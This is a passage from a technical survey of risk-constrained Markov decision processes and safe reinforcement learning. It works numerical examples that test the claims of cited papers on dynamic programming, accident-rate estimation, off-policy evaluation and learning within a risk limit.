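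Dynamic programming therefore works if the agent keeps track of its remaining allowance. Let V(x, s) be the best expected reward from state x with a risk of at most s. At each step, the agent chooses an action a and an allowance s_y for each possible next living state y, such that

κ(x, a) + Σ_{y∈H} P(x, a, y) s_y ≤ s,

and it may also randomise over such choices. The difficulty is that s is continuous, so the algorithm has to compute a whole curve for each state instead of one number. For deterministic policies and discounted costs, Chang (2023), in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality*, derives a recursion that similarly links a constrained problem to a family of subproblems.

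Another approach is to search for the right penalty weight on risk above the limit. *On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning for safety-constrained Markov decision process* (2023) treats the problem as a zero-sum game and applies a form of value iteration to the Lagrangian, which is the reward minus the weighted excess risk. In such a game, one player chooses the policy and the other chooses the weight.

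Changing allowances can have disturbing results in states that the agent rarely reaches. Chong and colleagues imagine someone who wants to limit the chance of going broke before retirement and who may win a lottery. If the chance of winning is below 1/11, the optimal plan is to squander any winnings, no matter how much the winner can afford to spend, because a win is so unlikely that ruin after one hardly affects the overall chance of going broke. Similarly, a p-safe robot may be certain to crash after entering some state, as long as it seldom enters that state.

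Haviv's remedy is to apply the limit to each run separately. But Chong and colleagues point out that no policy can then satisfy the limit in Haviv's example. Applied to p-safety, this remedy would ban accidents entirely, because a single run either has an accident or does not.

### Requiring safety from every state

A less drastic remedy is to require S(x) ≤ 0.5 in all three living states of the example. The best policy then takes action 1 with probability 0.625 in state 3 and 4/7 in state 2, and always takes action 2 in state 1. All three states have a risk of exactly 0.5, and the expected reward from state 1 is about 3.77. Applying the limit in all three states therefore reduces the expected reward by about 5 per cent.

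This problem is harder in general. Each starting state has its own occupation measure, and all of them must give the same action probabilities. This condition is nonlinear, so adding more risk limits to the linear program is not enough. There may also be no policy that is best from every state.

In *Safe Dynamic Programming*, Wisniewski and Bujorianu propose a Bellman recursion for this problem. They collect the deterministic policies that are p-safe from every living state, then choose the best of these at each step. In the five-state example, every such policy takes action 2 in states 2 and 3, so the recursion gives a reward of 2.18 from state 1. This is correct for deterministic policies but far below the 3.77 possible with randomised policies.

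In other models, the recursion can give an answer that no permitted policy achieves. Suppose the agent passes through state x and then state y on its way to the goal. In each state, a safe action gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives a reward of 2 but has a 0.3 probability of causing an accident that ends the run. With p = 0.4, the agent may take the risky action in one state but not in both, since the total risk would then be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

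The recursion optimises each state separately. It allows the risky action in y because one p-safe policy takes it, and the risky action in x because a different p-safe policy takes it. The resulting value from x is 2 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.4, but the best deterministic p-safe policy takes the risk only in y and earns 3.

The recursion works when the safety rule restricts each state independently, as the preprint's rule for individual steps does. At p = 0.5, that rule requires that an accident at the next step be no more likely than reaching the goal at that step. In the five-state example, this permits action 1 with probability up to 0.625 in state 3 and 4/7 in state 2. Dynamic programming with randomised actions then gives 3.77, which in this example is the true optimum among policies that are safe from every state.

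According to the same preprint, the problem has no duality gap, meaning that the bound obtained by penalising risk equals the best achievable value. The theorem uses a separate multiplier for each state, but the proof moves these multipliers through the Green operator G as if they were all equal. The claim is correct when policies may be randomised and the risk limit applies to a single starting state, because it then follows from linear programming duality. In the calculation with λ = 3.4375, for example, the bound and the best achievable value both equal 3.96875.

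The claim is false when the policy must be safe from every state. The theorem's bound for state 1 accounts only for the risk from state 1, so it is still 3.969, while the best policy earns 3.77. There is also a gap when the limit applies to state 1 alone but the agent may use only deterministic policies, the best of which earns 3.02.

The principle of optimality fails for a recursion that applies the same limit p in every state, so dynamic programming cannot use that recursion. The 2024 paper's general claim that this failure makes dynamic programming unavailable is too strong. Dynamic programming still works with a fixed penalty on risk, with the remaining risk allowance as part of the state, or with a rule that restricts each state independently.

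### Several limits and nested requirements

A designer can impose several risk limits from the same starting state, such as one on collisions and another on running out of power. If each event ends the run, each limit adds one constraint to the linear program. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* cites earlier work showing that problems with several such limits can still be solved in polynomial time.

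Other requirements place one probability inside another. For example, a designer may ask that, with probability at least 0.99, the agent never enter a state from which its risk exceeds 0.1. Whether a state is acceptable then depends on the policy. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a temporal logic with probabilities, can express such requirements. Teichteil-Königsbuch proposed Path-Constrained Markov Decision Processes, a model in which a designer solves a series of linear programs to optimise a policy under constraints written in a related logic.

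This flexibility makes finding a policy much harder. According to *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, deciding whether a deterministic memoryless policy can satisfy a PCTL formula is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. Some formulas require policies with memory and randomisation, and for these policies nobody knows whether any algorithm can always decide the question. The paper defines a smaller language, Continuing PCTL, that allows some nesting but excludes "or" and statements about the next step alone. It gives a value-iteration algorithm that finds a policy whenever some policy can meet every probability threshold with a margin. A policy that uses its whole allowance, like the optimum in the five-state example, has no such margin.

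## Estimating the risk from data when the model is unknown

The linear equations for the safety function cannot be solved without the transition probabilities. The simplest alternative is to run the policy many times from the same starting state and count how many runs enter the unsafe set U before the goal set E.

### Counting accidents over independent runs

If k of n runs have an accident, k/n is an estimate of the risk. To check a limit p, the designer also needs an upper bound that allows for luck. Suppose that none of the n runs has an accident. If the true risk is s, the probability of such a record is (1 − s)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of s at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

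(1 − s)ⁿ = 0.05, so s ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Certifying p = 0.001 therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs. For 99 per cent confidence the bound is 4.6/n, which means about 4,600 runs.

A single accident raises the 95 per cent bound to about 4.7/n, so the same certificate takes about 4,700 runs. The engineer has to choose the rule for accepting a policy before testing, because repeating failed batches makes a clean one more likely by chance. A policy with a risk of exactly 0.001 has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without an accident, but if the engineer starts a new batch after every failed one, the chance of at least one clean batch within 20 attempts rises to 64 per cent.

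The test also rejects many policies that meet the limit. A policy with a risk of 0.0005, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 3,000 clean runs. At a risk of 0.0001, the chance is 74 per cent.

Some runs may still be in the living set when the test ends. For an upper bound, the engineer should count them as accidents, because nobody knows how they would have finished.

If accidents are common, the designer may want the value of the risk rather than a yes or no. Hoeffding's inequality states that, for n independent runs,

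P(|k/n − S| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

The proof applies Markov's inequality to exp(a(k − nS)), where a is any positive number. Each run contributes a factor of at most exp(a²/8) to the expected value, so the probability that k/n exceeds S by ε or more is at most exp(na²/8 − naε). Setting a = 4ε gives exp(−2nε²). Doubling this bound also covers the case where k/n is below S by ε or more.

For a margin of ±0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 runs. This is enough for any true risk, and often more than necessary. For the policy in the five-state example, with a risk of 0.224, the usual normal approximation gives about 6,700 runs. Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to small risk limits, because the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the margin. A margin of ±0.001 takes 1.84 million runs, while 3,000 runs without a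 failure are enough to show, with the same confidence, that the risk is below 0.001.

### What invalidates these figures

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent. Suppose a delivery robot always crashes in fog and never otherwise, and 5 per cent of days are foggy, so its risk is 5 per cent. If a company makes 100 test runs a day for 30 days, the probability that it sees no fog is 0.95³⁰, or 21 per cent. The company would then have 3,000 runs without a crash and would certify the risk as at most 0.001, although the runs contain only 30 independent observations of the weather.

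The runs must also use the same policy. A learning agent that updates its policy after every run never tests any one policy 3,000 times. If it has no accidents in n runs, the bound of 3/n applies to the average risk of the policies it has used, and the latest one could be much worse than that average. Choosing the best of many tested policies causes a similar problem. If 100 policies each have a risk of 0.001 and are each run 3,000 times, about five will have no accidents, even though they are no safer than the others.

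The test result also applies only if the environment stays the same. A robot may pass its test on dry floors and later meet wet floors in 10 per cent of its runs. If its risk on a wet floor is 0.02, its overall risk is at least 0.002, twice the limit of 0.001. Likewise, a test in a simulator certifies the policy only for that simulator.

### Learning the safety function step by step

Counting uses each run only to assess its starting state. Temporal-difference (TD) learning, a standard way to estimate long-run reward, updates the estimate for every state on the path. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2023), in *Online Model-free Safety Verification for Markov Decision Processes Without Safety Violation*, apply it to the safety function. Whenever the agent moves from a living state x to a state y, it makes the update

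S(x) ← S(x) + α [c + S(y) − S(x)].

Here c is 1 if y is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the learning rate α is a small positive number. The stored S(y) is 0 for both unsafe and goal states, because the accident is already counted in c. The term in brackets is the difference between the prediction after the step and the prediction before it.

The expected value of c + S(y) is the one-step risk plus the average estimate over the next living states. This is the right-hand side of the equation for S, so the update can use observed moves in place of the unknown probabilities.

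The table shows three runs in the five-state example, with α = 0.1 and all estimates starting at 0.5. The policy takes action 1 in states 1 and 3 and action 2 in state 2, so the true values are 0.224, 0.16 and 0.8.

| Run | S(1) | S(2) | S(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 (unsafe) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 1 → 2 → 5 (goal) | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 (unsafe) | 0.495 | 0.46 | 0.595 |

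In the first run, only the last step changes an estimate, raising S(3) to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0 − 0.5) = 0.55. In the third run, the move from state 1 to state 2 lowers S(1), because the second run had lowered S(2). The move from state 2 to state 3 then raises S(2) to 0.45 + 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.46. The effect of an accident thus spreads to earlier states over several runs.

With a constant learning rate, the estimates never converge. At α = 0.1, the estimate for state 3 keeps varying around 0.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.09. For the estimates to converge, the agent must keep visiting every state, and the learning rates must shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3, … satisfy both conditions on the sums.

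Even then, TD learning yields only an estimate, because the theorem guarantees convergence to the right answer in the limit but gives no margin of error after a finite number of runs. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* accepts an approximately optimal reward but requires verified safety at the chosen tolerance. A designer with the same priorities can use TD learning to find a promising policy, then freeze it and count accidents in fresh runs.

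### Assessing an unsafe policy without running it

Both methods so far require the agent to follow the policy being tested, which may be dangerous. According to *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (2021), a model-free method cannot avoid unsafe events during training. The paper's method limits the number of these events while the agent looks for actions that never cause damage. Finding such actions is easier than finding the best action, because one accident is enough to rule an action out. This test does not work for p-safety with p above zero, because a single accident does little to distinguish a risk of 0.001 from one of 0.01.

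Mazumdar and colleagues developed an indirect method in two conference papers. The first, *Online learning of safety function for Markov decision processes* (2023), assumes that the agent knows the probabilities of entering U from the states near it. The agent can then use the one-step risk κ in place of c. In state 3 of the five-state example, it would add 0.8 at every visit under action 1, instead of 1 after an accident and 0 otherwise, which removes the noise from that estimate. The second, the model-free verification paper (preprint 2023, conference 2024), drops this assumption.

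The method distinguishes the target policy, whose risk the designer wants to know, from the behaviour policy, which the agent follows. The behaviour policy matches the target policy except in the proxy set, the living states through which the process must pass before it can enter U. In those states, the agent follows a baseline policy already known to be p-safe.

This is enough to keep every living state p-safe. A run that starts outside the proxy set can have an accident only by first entering some proxy state x′, so

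S(x) = Σ_{x′} P(x′ is the first proxy state reached from x) S(x′) ≤ max_{x′} S(x′).

If the baseline keeps the risk from every proxy state at or below p, the risk from every other living state is also at or below p. The 2024 reinforcement learning paper by Mazumdar and colleagues cites a stronger form of this result, in which every other living state is at least as safe as *each* proxy state. The five-state example shows that this form is false. Its proxy set is {2, 3}, but under the policy in the table above, state 1 has a risk of 0.224 and state 2 has a risk of 0.16.

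The designer has to know the proxy set beforehand, for instance from a map that shows which positions are next to an obstacle. If the proxy set is unknown, the agent can treat the whole living set as the proxy set and follow the baseline everywhere. Mazumdar and colleagues (2026) add a second condition, that the one-step risks of a proxy state's actions must sum to 1. The safety argument does not need this condition, and neither proxy state in their example meets it, since both sums are 0.8.

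### Correcting for the difference between the policies

Data from the behaviour policy show that policy's risk. To recover the target's risk, Mazumdar and colleagues use importance sampling, which gives more weight to actions that the target takes more often than the baseline. In a proxy state, the update becomes

S(x) ← S(x) + α ρ [c + S(y) − S(x)], with ρ = π(a | x)/π_S(a | x),

where π is the target and π_S the baseline. If the baseline takes an action half as often as the target, each observation of it counts double.

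Their test has eight living states, two unsafe states and two goal states. The target chooses between two actions at random, and the limit is p = 0.1. In the six proxy states, the baseline takes the safer of the two actions with probability 0.96. The agent learned for ten million episodes, each starting in a random living state. The table compares the results with the exact values for four states, rounded to three decimal places.

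| State | Target, exact | Target, estimate | Behaviour, exact | Behaviour, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.714 | 0.714 | 0.088 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.691 | 0.073 | 0.064 |
| 4 | 0.788 | 0.787 | 0.090 | 0.089 |
| 6 | 0.300 | 0.304 | 0.031 | 0.016 |

The agent estimated that the target policy has a risk of up to 79 per cent, while following a policy whose risk never exceeded 9 per cent. All eight estimates for the target policy are within 0.007 of the exact values.

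The estimates for the behaviour policy are worse, although they need no correction. Seven of the eight are too low, and the one for state 6 is about half the exact value. An error this large after ten million episodes is unlikely to be due to chance, although the paper describes the estimates as converging to the true values. The learning rate also fails to satisfy the convergence conditions, because in the second half of the experiment it halves about every 45,000 episodes at first and then faster, so the sum of the rates would stay finite however long the agent continued.

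"Without safety violation" in the paper's title means that the behaviour policy stays within the risk limit of 0.1, which it does. Its exact risk, averaged over the eight starting states, is 0.064, so ten million episodes involve about 640,000 accidents. These are harmless in a simulation, but with a real machine the designer would have to limit the number of runs as well as the risk of each one.

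### The price of rarely trying an action

For the five-state example, the 2026 paper uses a baseline that takes the risky action 1 with probability 0.1 in states 2 and 3, and chooses at random in state 1. The baseline's risk from state 1 is 0.087 (the paper gives 0.116). If the target always takes action 1 in state 3, then ρ is 1/0.1 = 10 when the agent takes action 1 there and 0 when it takes action 2.

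With α = 0.01 and a current estimate of 0.5, an accident after action 1 raises the estimate to 0.5 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.55. Nine visits in ten leave the estimate unchanged, and the tenth has ten times the usual effect. The average change is the same as if the agent had followed the target policy, but the individual changes vary much more.

The simplest form of importance sampling averages ρc over the visits to state 3. Each visit contributes 10 with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and otherwise 0. The mean is 0.8, which is correct, but the variance is 100 × 0.08 − 0.8² = 7.36, compared with 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the target policy. The agent therefore needs 46 times as many visits for the same precision. The TD update instead multiplies the whole correction by ρ. When the estimate is near the true value, the variance of the weighted correction is 1.6, so the agent still needs ten times as many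 visits as under the target policy.

With ten times as many visits and a tenth of the probability of taking action 1, the agent takes that action as many times as it would in a direct test and has as many accidents from it. The baseline lowers the risk of each run, but estimating the action's risk still requires trying it, so the same number of accidents is spread over more runs.

A stricter limit makes the estimation slower. For state 3 to be p-safe, the baseline may take action 1 with probability at most p/0.8. At p = 0.001, that is one visit in 800, so the weight is 800. Collecting 100 trials of the action then takes about 80,000 visits.

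The risk of an action cannot be estimated from the baseline's data if the baseline never takes that action. An agent that always takes action 2 in state 3 sees the same runs whether action 1 leads to an accident with probability 0.8 or never. The formula for ρ would also divide by zero. In the paper's pseudocode, the agent applies "a safe action" in proxy states, meaning one that cannot lead into U. If followed literally, this would make the target's risk impossible to learn. The twelve-state test avoids the problem because the baseline takes the other action 4 per cent of the time.

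The TD update uses only one weight at a time. Methods that reweight whole runs multiply the weights of all the decisions in a run, so the variance can grow exponentially. *More Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation through Regularized Targeted Learning* (2019) describes a small test problem in which importance sampling may have high variance. In one state, the behaviour policy takes two actions with probabilities 0.73 and 0.27, and the target policy reverses these probabilities. The average squared weight of one decision in this state is 0.27²/0.73 + 0.73²/0.27, or about 2.07. The agent makes ten of these decisions in a run of 20 steps, so the average squared weight of a run is about 2.07¹⁰, or nearly 1,500, although the two policies do not differ greatly at any single step.

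One remedy is to mix the target into the behaviour policy. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) does this in Cliffwalk, a simulated 4 × 12 grid with a cliff along the bottom edge. At each step the agent follows the target with probability λ and otherwise moves at random. No weight can then exceed 1/λ, and every action that the target might take has a positive probability. But following the target and moving at random can both be dangerous, so this remedy suits simulators better than real machines.

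### Bounds from statistical model checking

Computer scientists who verify software and hardware call the sampling approach statistical model checking. Its guarantees are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true value. For a fixed policy, the method is to count accidents as above, which gives a bound on the risk.

Estimating the highest or lowest risk over all policies is harder, because there are too many policies to test each one. Some tools choose actions at random, and others sample a number of policies and report the most extreme result. For the highest risk, both methods give only a lower bound. In the five-state example, choosing actions at random gives a risk of 0.42 from state 1, about half the worst policy's risk of 0.8.

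*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (Brázdil, Chatterjee et al., 2014) gave the first statistical method with both lower and upper bounds for MDPs with no limit on the number of steps. The method is a sampled version of interval iteration that stores a lower and an upper bound for each state-action pair. To update a pair, it averages the bounds of many observed next states, which with high probability gives a value close to the true weighted average. If the process stays in one region for a very long time, the region is probably an end component, and the algorithm treats it separately. The algorithm stops when the two bounds for the starting state are close enough.

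The guarantee depends on a long proof. In *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), the same group rewrote the work, corrected several errors and reported problems in an earlier learning algorithm it was based on. They describe the main contribution as proving that such bounds are possible at all. The method has to try dangerous actions many times to bound their risk, so it needs a simulator or a system in which accidents do little harm.

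Very small risks are still hard to certify by counting, since p = 10⁻⁶ takes three million runs without an accident. Brázdil and colleagues mention importance splitting for rare events but leave it to future work. This technique divides the path to an accident into stages. Suppose one run in 100 comes close to an obstacle, one in 100 of those touches it, and one in 100 of those breaks something. The total risk is then 10⁻⁶, and a few thousand runs per stage may be enough to estimate it. The simulator must be able to restart from the states reached at the end of each stage.

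### Bounds from a learned model

An agent can also estimate the transition probabilities and then calculate the risk as if they were exact. It can then assess a policy that nobody has run, provided it has tried all of the policy's actions in the states where the policy would take them. *RECREG* (2026) learns a model in this way and uses exact or statistical model checking to calculate the probability of an accident within a fixed horizon. It proves a PAC bound on the error.

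Small errors in the model accumulate over the horizon. If the estimated probabilities for each state and action differ from the true ones by at most e in total, the estimated probability of an accident within H steps can be wrong by up to He/2. To guarantee that estimate to within ±0.01 over 100 steps, e must be at most 0.0002. For an action with two possible outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 184 million trials, compared with 18,400 complete runs to test one policy directly. The larger figure assumes the worst case, in which every error increases the risk. In practice errors partly cancel, but a guarantee for all policies still requires far more data than a guarantee for one.

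*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several ways to estimate a model. The PAC method sometimes failed to produce a precise enough estimate because it needed more data than the others. Methods without a PAC guarantee were ready after one or two model updates in most of the environments.

Data about single steps can also give a bound without a full model. Wu and colleagues use a function like a barrier certificate, except that higher values are safer. Each successful step multiplies its value by at least γ, until the system reaches a region that no disturbance can push it out of. If the data show that each step succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, K steps all succeed with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. For example, with γ = 1.1 and a starting value of one tenth of the maximum, 25 steps are enough to reach the region. With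 ε = 0.001, the system then stays safe forever with probability at least 0.975. This bound again holds only with a chosen confidence, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

### The Lyapunov-based method of 2020

Huh and Yang, in *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications*, had earlier combined model-free estimation with a rule for changing the policy safely. They wanted to find the starting states that some policy can make p-safe, and to stay within the limit throughout the search.

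The agent starts with a safe baseline policy and learns, for each state, the risk V under the current policy and the expected number of steps T until the run ends. It then calculates the extra risk it can take per step, ε, which is the smallest value of (p − V)/T over the states that are already p-safe. The function L = V + εT never exceeds p in those states. The next policy can be any policy whose one-step risk plus the average of L at the next state is at most L at the current state. As with a barrier certificate, its total risk is then at most L, and so at most p in the p-safe states.

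In the five-state example with p = 0.5, suppose the current policy takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 elsewhere. Its risk is zero, and a run from state 1 lasts 2.18 steps on average. The allowance is therefore 0.5/2.18, or 0.229 per step, so in state 3 the next policy may take the risky action with probability up to 0.229/0.8, or 29 per cent.

A cautious agent rarely visits the edge of the region it knows to be safe, so its estimates there stay poor. Huh and Yang therefore add an exploratory policy that takes as much risk as the rule allows. They tested the method with a risk limit of 0.2 on a simulated object that the agent steers by setting its acceleration. After 100 rounds of a million steps each, the exploratory version had found 44 per cent of the states from which safety was achievable, compared with 34 per cent for ordinary Q-learning. On a simulated robot arm with neural networks,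 the exploratory version wrongly classified 4.1 per cent of all states as safe, compared with 7.3 per cent for the ordinary method.

The safety guarantee holds only if the learned values of V and T are exact, so in practice the method yields an estimate. The neural-network version also favours low estimates of risk, because it discounts future accidents and uses the lower of two predicted risks to avoid exaggerating the danger. This is a problem for a safety check, where underestimating the danger is worse than overestimating it.

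### EigenSafe and long-run safety

*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park et al., 2025) considers robots that have no goal at which risk stops being counted. The probability of staying safe forever is then usually zero from every state, so it cannot show which states are safer. The paper instead looks at how fast the probability of staying safe declines as the horizon grows.

Let Z(t, x) be the probability that the robot is still safe after t steps from state x. To get from Z(t, ·) to Z(t + 1, ·), one averages over the next state, with a value of 0 for unsafe states. This is a linear operation, and repeating it many times leaves only the part that shrinks most slowly:

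Z(t, x) ≈ C φ(x) gᵗ.

The dominant eigenvalue g, which lies between 0 and 1, gives the long-run rate at which the probability of still being safe declines for the whole system. The dominant eigenfunction φ shows how safe each state is relative to the others, and C is a constant. With g = 0.999, for example, the probability eventually falls by 0.1 per cent per step, or 63 per cent over 1,000 steps.

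Jang and colleagues train a neural network to find g and a version of φ for state-action pairs. For each observed step, the training penalises the difference between the function's next value and g times its current value. A second penalty keeps the largest value near 1, because otherwise a function equal to zero everywhere would satisfy the equation. Unlike many learned safety measures, this one needs no discount factor.

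In a test with a real robot arm pouring almonds into a pan, the network learned from 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures. At each step, the robot generated 50 possible actions and ranked them by their learned safety. It did best when it took the action ranked tenth. Always taking the top-ranked action worked less well, which the paper attributes to the network's unreliable values for actions unlike any in the data. The learned value also dropped when the robot had a poor grip on the bowl, before any almonds fell out. Each setting had only 20 trials, so even no failures would have left an upper bound of about 14 per cent on the risk.

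EigenSafe gives an estimate, not a bound. According to the paper, the method may overestimate safety while the policy is still changing, and it needs to learn from examples of failure.

The eigenvalue is also unsuitable for p-safety itself. If the goal counts as a safe state where the process stays, some runs remain safe forever, so g = 1 for every policy that can reach the goal. In the five-state example, a policy with no risk and one with a risk of 0.8 have the same eigenvalue. The eigenfunction is more useful because, when scaled to 1 at the goal, it equals 1 − S(x) in every living state. For the random policy, these values are 0.58, 0.56 and 0.6.

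The theory behind EigenSafe assumes that the process can get from any safe state to any other. It does not strictly cover this case, because a run cannot leave the goal. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026), which also uses an eigenvalue, makes a similar assumption. That assumption holds in the paper's grid world but fails in its simulated driving task. The learned policy had no violations in either test, so the method can work outside its theory, but only the experiment supports the driving result.

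## Keeping within the limit while still learning

The linear program for finding the best policy requires the true transition probabilities, and testing a fixed policy requires thousands of runs. An agent that learns while it works has neither, and it changes its policy from one episode to the next. Each of these policies should be p-safe, including the early ones.

Solving the linear program with estimated probabilities can produce a policy that is much riskier than estimated. Suppose the agent in the five-state example has tried action 1 in state 3 twice and reached the goal both times, which happens with probability 0.04. The estimated risk of that action is then zero. If the other estimates are correct, the program chooses a policy with an estimated risk of 0.08 and a true risk of 0.8.

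Mazumdar and colleagues (2024) avoid this by making the agent optimistic about reward, so that it tries actions it knows little about, and pessimistic about risk, so that those trials stay within the limit. *DOPE* (2021) had used the same combination for limits on expected cost.

### One episode of the algorithm

The agent knows the rewards, the limit p, the planned number of episodes K and an upper bound T on the length of a run. It also knows one safe action in each proxy state. Before each episode it does the following:

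1. It counts how often it has taken each action in each state, N(x, a), and how often each next state followed.
2. It divides these counts to get estimates P̂(x, a, y), and calculates an interval of half-width ε(x, a, y) around each one.
3. It solves a modified linear program, described below.
4. If the program has a solution, the agent follows the resulting policy for the whole episode. Otherwise it follows a baseline policy known to be p-safe.

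Let ε̂(x, a) be the sum of the widths ε(x, a, y) over all next states y, and let κ̂(x, a) be the estimated one-step risk. The program in step 3 is

maximise Σ_{x,a} γ(x, a) [r(x, a) + ε̂(x, a)]

subject to flow balance and

Σ_{x,a} γ(x, a) [κ̂(x, a) + 3ε̂(x, a)] ≤ p.

The agent chooses both the occupation measure γ and the transition probabilities P̃ used in the flow balance. It may pick any P̃ within the intervals, so it plans with the most favourable model the data allow. The term ε̂ in the objective is a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

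Flow balance now contains the product of two unknowns, γ(x, a) and P̃(x, a, y), so the program is no longer linear. Treating the product as a single unknown h(x, a, y), the expected number of moves from x to y under a, makes it linear again. The interval around P̂ becomes

(P̂ − ε) Σ_z h(x, a, z) ≤ h(x, a, y) ≤ (P̂ + ε) Σ_z h(x, a, z).

This extended program has one variable for each combination of living state, action and next state. The five-state example has 30 variables. A model with 10,000 states and four actions has up to 400 million, and the agent has to solve the program before every episode.

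### How wide the intervals are

The widths come from the empirical Bernstein inequality:

ε(x, a, y) = √(4P̂(1 − P̂)L/N) + 14L/(3N), with L = ln(2|X||A|K/δ).

Here |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and N is short for N(x, a). For the five-state example with K = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, L is 14.5. An estimate of 0.8 then has a width of about 0.16 after 1,000 visits and 0.01 after 100,000.

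Since the agent visits each state at most once per episode in this example, 100,000 visits to a state take at least 100,000 episodes. Planning for a million episodes raises the second width only to 0.013, because K appears inside a logarithm.

The Bernstein width shrinks when P̂ is close to 0 or 1, which helps with rare accidents. Hoeffding's inequality would give the same width whatever the value of P̂. After 100,000 visits with K = 1,000, an estimate of 0.001 has a Bernstein width of 0.0014.

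Each interval fails with a small probability, and these probabilities sum to at most 2δ over all transitions and episodes. This argument has a gap because the number of visits to a state depends on what the agent has seen so far. The inequality therefore has to hold for every possible number of visits, up to KT, and not only once per episode. The published formula is loose enough to cover this as long as T is at most 2|A|K/δ, which is 400,000 in the example.

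### Why the policies are safe

Suppose that every interval contains the true probability. Let S be the true safety function of the chosen policy, and Ŝ the one calculated from κ̂ and P̃. With all quantities averaged over the policy's actions, the two functions satisfy

S = κ + PS and Ŝ = κ̂ + P̃Ŝ.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

S − Ŝ = (κ − κ̂) + (P − P̃)S + P̃(S − Ŝ).

The last term is the same difference one step later. Substituting repeatedly shows that S(x₀) − Ŝ(x₀) is the expected sum of the first two terms over a run in the model P̃.

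The first term is at most ε̂, because each estimated probability of entering U is off by at most its width. In the second, the truth is within one width of the estimate, and so is P̃, so the two are at most two widths apart. As S never exceeds 1, this term is at most 2ε̂. Therefore

S(x₀) ≤ Σ_{x,a} γ(x, a) [κ̂(x, a) + 3ε̂(x, a)] ≤ p.

All the intervals hold together with probability at least 1 − 2δ, and in that case every policy in all K episodes is p-safe.

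Two widths would be enough for the guarantee, and the third only adds caution. The first term involves only transitions into U and the second only transitions within the living set. No transition appears in both, so their sum is at most 2ε̂.

### How long the agent has to wait

The inflated constraint is very strict at first. After 1,000 visits to state 3 with action 1, the five widths add up to 0.53. Adding three times that sum to the estimated risk of 0.8 gives 2.39, so the program uses a higher risk for this action than the value of 1 that a certain accident would have.

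In a run of 1,000 episodes, the program never has a solution, so the agent would follow the baseline to the end. Every episode passes through state 1, so the constraint always includes the widths for one of that state's actions. Even if the agent took the same action there each time and always saw the same outcome, the last part of the formula alone would contribute 3 × 5 × 14L/(3 × 999), or 1.02, before the final episode, which is above every possible p.

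With p = 0.5, a rough calculation suggests that the agent first uses a learned policy after about 15,000 episodes, or about 9,000 with two widths instead of three. Mazumdar and colleagues report that regret falls as the agent learns in this example. For that to happen, either the runs must be far longer than 1,000 episodes or the intervals must be narrower than the formula gives.

Much of the width comes from transitions that cannot happen. The process can move from state 3 only to states 4 and 5, but the sum includes all five states because the agent does not know which moves are possible. A designer who knows in advance that some moves are impossible, for instance because a robot cannot jump across a room, can leave them out of the sum.

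Even with plenty of data, the margin reduces the reward. With a million planned episodes and 100,000 visits to each state-action pair, the inflation for the optimal policy is about 0.16, so the agent can use only about 0.34 of its 0.5 allowance. Each unit of allowance is worth 3.4375 in reward, as calculated earlier, so leaving 0.16 unused lowers the reward by roughly 0.55 from the optimal 3.97. The optimistic model recovers a little of that loss.

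### The baseline policy

Many papers assume the designer already has a safe baseline, but Mazumdar and colleagues construct one. In their 2024 version, a safe action is one that never leads directly into U. In each proxy state, the baseline takes the safe action with probability q and splits the remaining probability among the other actions. In other states, it can act at random.

The one-step risk is then at most 1 − q, even if every other action is certain to cause an accident. A run has at most T steps, so the total risk is at most T(1 − q). It stays within the limit if

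q ≥ 1 − p/T.

In the five-state example, where p = 0.5 and T = 5, q must be at least 0.9. For p = 0.01 and T = 1,000, q must be at least 0.99999. At that minimum, the baseline departs from the safe action once in 100,000 decisions, or about once in 100 full-length runs. If a proxy state has two actions, the agent has to visit it about 100 million times to try the riskier action 1,000 times.

The rule is cautious because it is based on the worst case for every action and every step. In the five-state example, it allows the risky action 10 per cent of the time, which gives a risk of 0.087 from state 1, although the limit of 0.5 would permit that action in about 60 per cent of visits to states 2 and 3. Calculating the 60 per cent figure requires the probabilities that the agent is trying to learn, but partial knowledge can be enough to relax the rule. A designer who knows that a run makes at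 most two visits to proxy states, and that no action has a one-step risk above 0.8, can lower q to 1 − 0.5/(2 × 0.8), or 0.69.

Some environments have no completely safe action. Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning using Entropy Regularizer*, a version of the 2026 paper discussed in earlier sections, accept an action whose one-step risk is at most h. The risk per step is then at most qh + (1 − q), and the condition becomes

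q ≥ (1 − p/T)/(1 − h).

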